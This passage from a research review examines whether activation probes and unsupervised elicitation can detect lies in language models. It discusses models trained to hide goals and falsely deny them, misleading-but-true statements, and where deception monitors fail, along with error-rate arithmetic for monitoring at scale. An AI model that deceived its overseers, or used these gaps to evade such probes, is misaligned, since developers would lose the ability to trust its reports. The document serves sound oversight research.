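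Von Klinski and colleagues count a falsehood told on request as a lie, but Ying and colleagues label it honest in their pretend-dishonesty set, so no probe could do well by both standards. People who want to know whether a claim about a virus is true need a probe that meets von Klinski and colleagues' standard, regardless of what the model had been told to say.

### Does broader training solve the problem?

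If narrow training data cause these failures, wider data should help. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, using factual questions that the models had to answer honestly or falsely. Every probe scored at least 0.998 on new questions of the same sort. Kumar then asked for answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, poetry and formal academic prose, and the average score for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.485. A new probe trained with four of the styles added to its data averaged 0.983 on the other four.

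The two probes used different layers of the model, so comparing them does not support Kumar's conclusion that the collapse was entirely a result of narrow training data. On the four styles left out of training, the first probe averaged 0.485, while a probe at the second layer, trained without any styles, averaged 0.921. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer, and the varied data account only for the rise from 0.921 to 0.983. Probes at both layers scored nearly perfectly on plain answers, so a test on plain answers would not have shown which layer was safer.

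The probes may not have been detecting falsehood. In 29 to 41 per cent of the training examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the right answer despite the instruction to lie. Probes on the two model sizes Kumar checked flagged these correct answers as readily as real lies, so they were probably detecting the instruction. The probes also transferred poorly to another kind of lie, with the standard probe on the 27-billion-parameter model scoring 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark in which models contradict their own beliefs.

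A probe's training data may contain a direction that transfers even when the probe misses it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play lies in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then limited the probe to about 15 of the directions along which the training activations varied most. With the right choice of directions, the scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832.

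But they had used labelled examples of the new lies to choose among the directions. When a language model chose from descriptions of the directions instead, without seeing the new lies, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, also avoided labelled lies, by comparing a model's activations when it played deceptive characters with its activations when it played honest ones. This improved transfer in two small Llama models. Al Zami and colleagues extended the method to larger models, where it beat single-dataset probes on three of the four Liars' Bench models but failed on Qwen.

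On an optimistic reading of these results, models have a shared direction for truth or lying, and broad enough training will find it. On a pessimistic one, the training data must already include the type of lie one hopes to catch. Ying and colleagues' joint probe fits both readings, because its training included every type on which they tested it. Tests that leave a type out of broad training are more informative. On Llama, Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets except the one under test, and it averaged about 0.92 when the false denials of knowledge are left out of the average.

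Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for optimism in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, mostly of falsehoods that anyone could spot because they contradict something earlier in the conversation. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The final answer may be true or false whether or not the earlier one was honest, so "yes" is sometimes a lie and sometimes the truth. They then tested the probes on lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript.

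One test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. All four types of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. Another language model judged which answers were false, and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the clear cases, so the test was easier than real use would be.

*Telling FIBS* also reports a test on eight versions of a Qwen model that had been trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Probe AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying when asked worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the most elaborate probe.

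Earlier work had found probes ineffective on most of these models. It can be hard to tell whether the probe or the test is at fault, because models trained to lie in such experiments may not believe what they are supposed to be hiding (Cooney, Africa and Irving, *Did you lie?*, 2026). Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect this of the model with a score of 0.63. Its score rose to 0.93 once they put an example of its hidden behaviour into the conversation.

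They also trained one of the eight models to promote a fictional company to business customers and deny doing so. The probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials to business customers, at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. It caught only 2 per cent of the false denials to users on the free plan, whom the model had been trained to treat normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-plan persona may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, the low detection rate would not be a fault in the probe, but a developer who tested the model only as a free user would still have missed the goal.

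A broadly trained probe thus often works on unfamiliar types of lies, so the pessimistic view is too strong. But a good average doesn't show which type the probe will fail on, and a developer may not find out in a field where people can't reliably label statements as true or false.

### Harder questions

Nearly all these tests vary the topic or the kind of lie. There is much less evidence about whether a probe still works when the system's skill varies, as it does in an uneven system. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, came closer to testing this by keeping the topic fixed and making the statements harder. They used four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. Their simplest statements were like "The city of Paris is in France."

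In the model's later layers, a truth probe trained on these statements transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of facts. In some early layers, it scored nearly zero on negated statements despite being almost perfect on the original ones. Even in the later layers, it did much worse on statements about how many of five listed cities were in a certain country. Training on lists of two cities did not help, and that probe scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so there was a signal that training on the easier lists had missed.

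Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Small models may not know the answer to such a sum if they have to judge it without writing anything down, and then there is no latent knowledge for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not check what the models themselves would answer, and the harder statements were also longer.

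*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) measures difficulty by human standards, such as a question's grade level. On hard school science questions, easy examples in the prompt gave Llama-2-70B about 96 per cent of the benefit of hard ones. For mathematics problems sorted by number of steps, the figure was 79 per cent, plus or minus 60 points. Because these results come from prompting, they show that easy examples can elicit correct answers to harder questions, but not that a probe would transfer from easy questions to hard ones.

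Neither study varies the model's skill relative to the people checking it, because questions that are hard for people may be easy for a model, and vice versa. A direct test would give people and the model the same questions, train a probe on the questions people answer better, and test it on the ones the model answers better.

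## What does a probe read where the model knows more, or less, than the people checking it?

That test would still need an answer key. People can often produce one for questions the model answers better than they do, by finding better specialists or waiting for events to settle the matter. They can't produce one for questions only the model can answer, so they would have no reliable labels for training or testing a probe. An uneven system will raise this problem in some fields. In others it will know less than its checkers, and its activations may contain no knowledge for a probe to find.

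### Training a probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) for questions that people cannot label. CCS trains a probe on pairs of texts that differ only in their last word, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". To stop the probe from just detecting that word, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training reduces the sum of a consistency loss, which is zero when p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, and a confidence loss, which is zero when one of them is 0.

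| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows have the same total but opposite answers. Burns and colleagues decided which end of the scale meant "true" by choosing whichever reading scored better on the test questions. This uses the test labels and guarantees an accuracy of at least 50 per cent.

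Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS got 71.2 per cent of questions right. Asking the model directly got 67.2 per cent and a probe trained with labels got 83.7 per cent, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the two. Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. But most of the models were robust to this, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the extra text may have lowered accuracy just because it was unusual.

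The main criticism is that many properties besides truth are consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it has an odd number. Both losses would be zero for every question, although the outputs don't depend on whether cats are mammals. The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them.

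Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues showed that training a probe with CCS sometimes finds a feature other than the correct answer. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted what Alice thought of the film. In a subtler version, the prompt included an explanation that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, then gave her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics.

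The consistency loss may not be responsible for most of CCS's success. Burns and colleagues also tried using the direction in which the paired activations differed most, without requiring consistency, and got 70.1 per cent. Both methods seem to find whatever differs most within the pairs once the effect of the last word is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a method meant to remove other distracting features too, but notes that the most prominent remaining feature may still not be knowledge.

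### Burns's test for superhuman models

Burns had foreseen that CCS might find the "what a human would say" feature instead of a superhuman model's own belief. But he expected such a model to have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and work out which one was the model's belief.

He proposed doing so with questions that no person can answer. On these, the "what a human would say" feature should be near 50 per cent, while the model's belief should be close to 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose there are 100 such questions and the model knows the answers to 60.

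| | 60 questions the model knows | 40 questions it does not know | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's belief | 95% or 5% | 50% | 27 points |
| What a human would say | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The two features differ only on the 60 questions, and nobody can identify those beforehand. That does not matter much in this example, because the average over all 100 questions still shows which feature gives higher confidence. But if the model knew only 5 of the 100 answers, the average distance would be 2.25 points, which noise in the probe could easily hide. So if a system knows a lot of virology but little law, the test might work only for virology.

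A model can also be confident and wrong. Suppose it is as confident about the 40 questions it doesn't know as about the 60 it does. Its belief is now at 95 or 5 per cent on every question, so it passes the test more easily than before. If it gets 57 of the 60 right, and 20 of the 40 right by luck, it makes 23 mistakes, and the checkers cannot tell which answers are wrong.

Burns's test also assumes that people recognise when they are missing information. One reader objected that people may wrongly think they have all the relevant facts, so the human feature could be very confident on the questions where it disagrees with the model's belief. With the SmartVault's perfect fake, for example, anyone who watched the video would confidently say the diamond was safe, so the human feature would be near 100 per cent and the test would not expose it.

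Burns suggested that a model might also represent what a misaligned AI would say. This third feature could pass as well, because it would be as confident as the model's own belief. He thought researchers might be able to tell the two apart because a system that lies deliberately has to keep track of when it is lying, but he only sketched how they would do it.

Burns's plan depends on there being few candidates. He imagined between two and eight, and thought even 1,024 would be manageable. Another reader replied that there could be far more. If a model stores d unrelated facts, each in its own direction, and stores the negation of each fact in the opposite direction, then a probe can label either member of each pair true and remain consistent. That gives 2ᵈ consistent probes, or 8 for three facts and about 10³⁰ for a hundred, and only one of them is right about every fact. The reader did not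 think real networks store facts so neatly, but expected them to store groups of facts, such as those that one political party believes, which could combine in similar ways. Farquhar and colleagues also expect models to represent the beliefs of many groups and famous people, since this helps to predict what they write.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ARC report, thought the main question was whether it is simpler to extract the truth from a model than to extract whatever answer would minimise the training loss. If truth is a single direction, and working out a convincing falsehood takes a long calculation, then a linear probe can find the truth but is too small to do the calculation. He thought the choice between labelled and unlabelled data was less important, because unsupervised methods mostly work when the activations represent truth in a simple way, and labelled probes need much the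 same condition.

Christiano was less sure why a model would represent claims in ordinary language so simply once it understood things that people do not. He still gave better than even odds that it would, "at least for some time past human level". Burns put the chance at 75 to 80 per cent, mostly because he thought developers could easily change the prompts or training so that a model would do this.

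Neither figure is based on measurements of superhuman models, but Christiano's is close to what the bootstrapping argument requires of probes. His figure is hard to apply to an uneven system, though, because the system passes human level at different times in different subjects. If the simple representation of truth fades as a model gets further above human level, probes will fail first in its strongest subjects, where the people checking it are least able to notice. The argument from simplicity is also weaker if the model represents "what a human would say" just as simply.

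### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Some researchers have tried to imitate this situation with questions whose answers they know. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 small models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the model was giving wrong answers.

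Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the available truth a probe recovered. If A is its AUROC on Bob's hard questions, the share recovered is

(A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor).

A probe trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes had an AUROC of 0.53, the floor, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts had an AUROC of 0.87, the ceiling. The best method, a probe trained with labels on pairs of texts like those in CCS, scored 0.79 and recovered about 75 per cent of the gap. When the probe had to generalise only from Alice's prompts to Bob's, and not also from easy questions to hard ones, the best method recovered 89 per cent.

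This is encouraging, and better than Jayabahu's later results with allies and rivals might suggest. But while probes in the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth on Bob's questions, those in later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output. Results also varied widely by subject. The best method recovered 92 per cent of the gap on film and product sentiment and 88 per cent on multiplication, but only 49 per cent on subtraction and 40 per cent on science questions. Recovery was a little lower when the researchers changed all of a model's weights instead of making a light adjustment, so the light adjustment may have left the original knowledge unusually easy to find.

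Unlabelled data did not help CCS. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when they trained it on all the questions, including the hard ones, where a method without labels should be most useful. However, CCS rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers, and its score on easy questions was a good guide to its score on hard ones, while the labelled probes were less predictable.

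A related approach is to fine-tune a capable model on labels that contain errors, in the hope that the model's own knowledge will correct them. Burns and others studied this in 2023 as "weak-to-strong generalisation". Whether it can work depends on the kind of errors. Suppose 20 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, no simple rule reproduces them, and a model that learns the simplest rule can become more accurate than its labels. If they all come from a common misconception, "what people believe" fits every label, while the truth fits only 80 per cent of them. A more capable model would then be better at finding the wrong rule, because that rule fits the labels best. Training only on questions easy enough to label correctly avoids this problem, and the earlier study of school science found that easy examples gave almost all the benefit of hard ones. However, the hard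 questions in that study were hard for pupils, and some people could still answer them.

By 2025, researchers had a stronger method that needed no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a study from Anthropic and other groups, describes Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of true and false labels that do not contradict one another and that the model can easily predict from each other. It then fine-tunes the model on those labels. On checking mathematics solutions, spotting common misconceptions and rating chatbot answers, this worked as well as training on correct labels and better than training on crowd workers' labels. It also did significantly better than human labels on tasks where the models were far better than people, which is good evidence that human labels can hold a model back. But the researchers needed answers from another source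 to score those tasks, so the study did not test the method on tasks that nobody could check.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this success. If the model assigns probability P to a whole set of labels, describing that set takes −log₂ P bits. A set with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 takes 10. Searching for coherent labels therefore means searching for the set that the original model can describe in the fewest bits. This raises Christiano's question about simplicity again, because for a model trained on human writing, "what people believe" may take no more bits to describe than the truth.

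### Harder tests of the same methods

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks make such methods look better than they are. They tested probes and prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models, using data with three problems that benchmarks tend to leave out. They did not test fine-tuning, so the results apply only indirectly to Internal Coherence Maximization.

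The first problem is that a method can pick up a feature that stands out more than the truth. The methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to each mathematics question. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, picked at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The failure was even clearer when Canavan and colleagues asked which statements from a political fact-checking website were factually correct. Nearly every method's labels matched the speakers' political leaning better than the facts. Even a probe trained on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers made this mistake, so having some reliable labels did not prevent it.

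The second problem is that one answer may be much more common than the other. A developer looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless ones. When at least 99 per cent of the training commands were harmless, only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Easy labels helped a lot here, although they had not helped with political statements. Combining them with unsupervised training, or combining many unsupervised probes, only sometimes helped.

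Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed until they cause serious harm, because people most want these methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

### When the model does not know either

The third problem concerns questions the model cannot answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and keep the value judgements in the middle. To measure this, they calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from mathematics. If the two groups have the same average score and variances V_m and V_p, that share is

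V_m / (V_m + V_p).

This measure is 50 per cent for a method that is equally confident about mathematics and politics, and nearly 100 per cent for an ideal one. Several methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no method that lacked correct labels for the task reached 60 per cent on this measure. At 60 per cent, a method's scores spread only about 1.2 times as widely on mathematics as on politics.

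This is a problem for any test that treats confidence as a sign of knowledge, including Burns's. But it is only indirect evidence about ignorance, because a value judgement has no correct answer, whereas a question about an obscure virus has one that the model doesn't know. The two groups of texts also looked so different that some methods could separate them by source.

A model may have no settled belief about such a question. Burns and colleagues noted that CCS only works if the model can tell whether a statement is true and does so while reading it, and they did not know when these conditions hold. An answer that changes with the wording is one warning sign. Farquhar and colleagues asked the same questions about common misconceptions with and without an instruction to take each question literally. The instruction made the probes more accurate in their main model. Either the model's judgement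 depended on the wording or the probes were detecting something else, and we cannot tell which from the accuracy figures.

At other times a model will have a settled belief that is false. It may have learned an outdated dose for a medicine from thousands of web pages and have no information that contradicts it. If it repeats the dose, it has made an honest error. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines a lie as a false statement that the model makes despite "knowing" the truth in a demonstrable sense. Researchers who build datasets need a more mechanical rule. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and it got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. That rule excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway, so a high score on the resulting dataset doesn't show how often a probe would catch them.

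Even a perfect lie probe would miss a model's honest mistakes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements, of which 830 are true, 150 are honest errors and 20 are lies. The probe flags the 20 lies, but 150 of the remaining 980 statements, about 15 per cent, are still false. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would do no better, because the model believes those 150 statements. Only people or tools with independent knowledge of the subject can catch them.

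*How to Catch an AI Liar* describes a detector that gives the model a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie. A simple classifier then uses the replies to predict whether the model was lying. The checkers don't need to know whether the original statement was true, which is useful when the model knows more than they do. But because the detector doesn't test the statement itself, it cannot catch a model that is sincerely mistaken.

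*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an agent's decisions are close enough to the best possible ones, its best guess is always correct about any fact that meets the paper's definition of "guessable" from what it observes. The gap between the agent's decisions and the best ones, called regret, has to stay small under a whole family of changes to the agent's circumstances. A system that makes excellent decisions in some circumstances and poor ones in others may not qualify, so the theorem offers little reassurance that a very capable but uneven model will make few honest errors about anything important.

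### Do models have beliefs to read?

Calling a model's errors honest assumes that the model has beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and an earlier probe trained on labelled data on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, according to *Truth is Universal*, classifiers trained on plain statements failed on statements containing "not". That paper describes a later probe, built to solve this problem, which sorted simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy, so that failure was probably not permanent.

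Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* is harder to overcome with a better probe. They argue that these methods are unlikely to succeed even if models do have beliefs. Part of the reason, as Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, is that consistency alone cannot identify the truth. A committed flat-earther can have consistent views, and a model that can imitate flat-earthers may represent those views. Adding more rules of logic would exclude careless sets of beliefs but still allow careful false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether models have beliefs, and say that the arguments against the possibility rest on a philosophical mistake.

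This objection is most serious where the checkers know little. In geography, people can dismiss the flat-earther's probe by comparing it with a map. Where nobody knows the answers, they would have to choose between several consistent probes on other grounds, such as which direction is simplest.

A model can also deceive people with statements that are misleading but not false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could do this reliably. For example, a seller might truthfully say that a car passed its last inspection but leave out that this was six years ago. A perfect truth probe would rate the seller's statement as true.

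### Finding real examples of lying

To test whether a probe can tell lies from honest errors, researchers need examples of both, and real lies are hard to obtain. Telling a model to lie is easy, but the probe may then detect the instruction rather than the lie. Training a model to say false things may change what it believes or just teach it a habit. For example, researchers have trained models to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Such a model might be deceiving people strategically, or it might have something closer to a reflex. To decide which, researchers would need to know its beliefs and goals, which the probe was supposed to reveal.

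*Did you lie?* is the most careful attempt to deal with this. Most existing models trained to lie can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say, so Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new ones that reason in writing before answering. They checked that the hidden belief appeared in this reasoning and that it carried over to tasks the models weren't trained on.

They also tested 31 open models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, whose prompts told them to lie or gave them some other reason to. All four lie detectors worked better on the more capable of these models, which is encouraging for anyone worried that probes will get worse as models improve. But every detector that used activations or the probabilities of the model's answers did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie. Only the fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, still did well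 on them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5.

Some of that success came from how they chose the examples. They confirmed each belief by finding it in the written reasoning, which favoured a detector that reads the same reasoning. A model that kept its belief out of its reasoning would have failed their check, although a probe would be most useful for catching that kind of liar. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

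The value of a probe depends on who knows the answer to each question. The same system can fall into all four boxes of the table below, each on a different subject. When the checkers do not know the answer, they usually cannot tell whether the model does, so they don't know which of the two right-hand boxes applies.

| | Checkers know the answer | Checkers do not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | People can label statements correctly, train a probe and test it. They need it least here, because they can also check the answers themselves. | A probe could be most useful here, but it has to carry over from easier questions. It may give the answer people would expect, and nobody can mark it wrong. |
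| **Model does not know the answer** | People can catch honest errors without a probe. Including these statements in the training data may teach the probe to track something other than belief. | A probe may show confidence where there is no knowledge, or correctly report a belief that is false. An honest error looks the same as a correct answer. |

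## How many probe errors can be tolerated when AI works fast and in many copies?

The harm from a probe's mistakes depends on its accuracy, but also on how many statements the system makes, how many of them are false, and in which fields the probe fails.

In an invented example, a system makes 1,000,000 statements, of which 10,000 are false. Of the false statements, 8,000 are in fields that people can check and 2,000 are in fields that nobody can check. The probe's recall, the share of false statements it catches, is 95 per cent in the checkable fields and 50 per cent in the others.

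| | False statements | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields people can check | 8,000 | 95% | 7,600 | 400 |
| Fields they cannot | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 86% | 8,600 | 1,400 |

The unchecked fields contain 20 per cent of the false statements but 71 per cent of the misses. A developer can measure recall only in the checkable fields, so she may assume it is 95 per cent everywhere and expect 500 misses instead of 1,400. A fall in recall from 95 to 50 per cent in the unchecked fields is plausible, given how badly some probes have done on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

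At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probe also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 true statements, so fewer than half of its 18,500 flags are right. If each flag takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 1,540 hours. A system that made a million statements a day would need nearly 200 full-time checkers, and in the unchecked fields the checkers still couldn't tell which flags were right.

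| Change to the example | Missed | Share of misses in unchecked fields | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 71% | 46% |
| Recall in checkable fields rises to 99% | 1,080 | 93% | 47% |
| Recall in unchecked fields rises to 75% | 900 | 56% | 48% |
| Recall in unchecked fields falls to 10% | 2,200 | 82% | 44% |
| 4,000 of the 10,000 falsehoods are in unchecked fields | 2,300 | 87% | 44% |
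| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, recall unchanged | 1,400 | 71% | 90% |
| Falsehoods are ten times rarer in every field | 140 | 71% | 8% |

Even perfect recall in the checkable fields would leave 1,000 misses. The total depends most on recall in the unchecked fields and the number of falsehoods there, neither of which the developer can measure. The false-alarm rate mainly affects the checkers' workload. It is also hard to reduce without losing recall, because raising the threshold on the same probe makes it miss more falsehoods.

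### Why a good average misleads

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* analyses a similar problem for people who rely on an AI system's answers without knowing where it is weak. The paper places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. If task x lies between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

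σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 4, it is 1 in the middle and 0.75 at one unit from either end.

Users can't see the known points, so they don't know whether a task is close to one or in the middle of a long gap. A task is also more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, because long gaps cover more tasks. The paper compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person at a random place on the bridge is on a long span 80 per cent of the time, so the span beneath them averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If known points occur at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a random task averages 2/λ. The expected error is then 1/(3λ), twice the error calculated from the average gap.

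The paper sets the value of using an answer at 1 − σ²(x)/q, where σ²(x) is the error on task x and q is the error at which an answer stops being worth using. When mistakes are serious or hard to check, q is small. A user who can't see σ²(x) should rely on the system only if q is at least 1/(3λ). At that threshold, relying on every answer gains nothing on average, but a user who could see σ²(x) and skip tasks where it exceeds q would gain about a third as much as from perfect answers.

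Adding knowledge improves the system without making it more even. With twice as many supports, the bridge's spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80 per cent of their time on the long ones. This assumes that new knowledge is as irregular as the old, but developers who could find the longest gaps could fill those first. Real users may also ask mostly about popular subjects, which training data cover well, and so run into gaps less often than the paper assumes.

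A developer who relies on a probe is like the user who can't tell how reliable an AI is on a particular task. She knows the probe's average recall on the test questions but not how its recall varies elsewhere.

### Copies repeat the same mistakes

More copies of the system won't fill these gaps, because copies of one model have the same weights and so lack the same knowledge. If they process identical text, their activations are essentially identical, and the probe gives the same result on each. They differ only in the text they have processed and in the random sampling of their output.

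Votes remove mistakes only if the voters make different ones. If five checkers are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. If they always err together, it is right 80 per cent of the time. Between these extremes, n checkers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ.

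*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Among the most accurate frontier models, the correlation was 0.56, so any number of them would be worth fewer than two. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even when they came from different companies.

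To estimate how often a majority is right, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the approximation

Φ[(p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/n_eff)],

where p is each voter's accuracy and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. Take ten voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right about 92 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, 79 per cent if the correlation is 0.21, and 71 per cent if it is 0.56.

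The judges' errors are correlated partly because some questions are hard for every model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) accounts for this by simulating judges who vote independently given a question's difficulty and correct answer. If the real panel is less accurate than the simulated one, the gap reflects mistakes that the judges share for other reasons.

Those studies compared different models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared repeated answers from the same model. Two Qwen3 models each answered every question eight times, and Althoubi calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has three wrong options, they matched 74 to 77 per cent of the time when the models reasoned before answering, and 61 to 65 per cent when they did not. Random choices among the wrong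 options would match 33 per cent of the time.

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike on all five benchmarks, but it also made them rarer. On one set of mathematics problems, voting closed about a quarter of the gap between single-answer accuracy and a perfect score, whether or not the models reasoned. So voting among copies can remove occasional errors, but not a mistake that most of the copies make. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found no meaningful benefit from sampling several answers on law school admission tests, although most of the leading models were already right at least 96 per cent of the time.

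Probes are also worse at detecting mistakes that copies repeat. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) examined wrong answers that a model gave in all 15 of its attempts. These errors were about as common or slightly more common in larger models, while other errors were much rarer. On science questions, a probe that judged whether Llama-3.1-8B's answers were correct had an AUROC of 0.92 when the wrong answers varied between attempts and 0.79 when they were always the same.

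Tan and colleagues raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87 by having a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, read Llama's answers and adding a probe on its activations. Models often differed in which mistakes they made consistently. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

Other comparisons are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, and more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, though at least one model was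 right on 98.4 per cent of questions.

These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6 per cent because the higher figures cover only questions both models got wrong, while the lower one includes questions the second model answered correctly. A second model helps much more on questions that only it can answer than on questions neither model can. The same reasoning applies to panels. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) treats differences between members' errors as decisive for whether a consensus works, and the most accurate votes in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* came from mixing frontier and open-weight models.

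### What developers use probes for

Developers already run probes on real traffic to detect misuse by users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. The selected probe combines scores from short stretches of text instead of averaging over the whole prompt, as a simple linear probe does.

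| Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions | 11% | 7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 14% | 9% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99% | 3% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63% | 26% |
| Missed attacks that another model had disguised | 48% | 42% |

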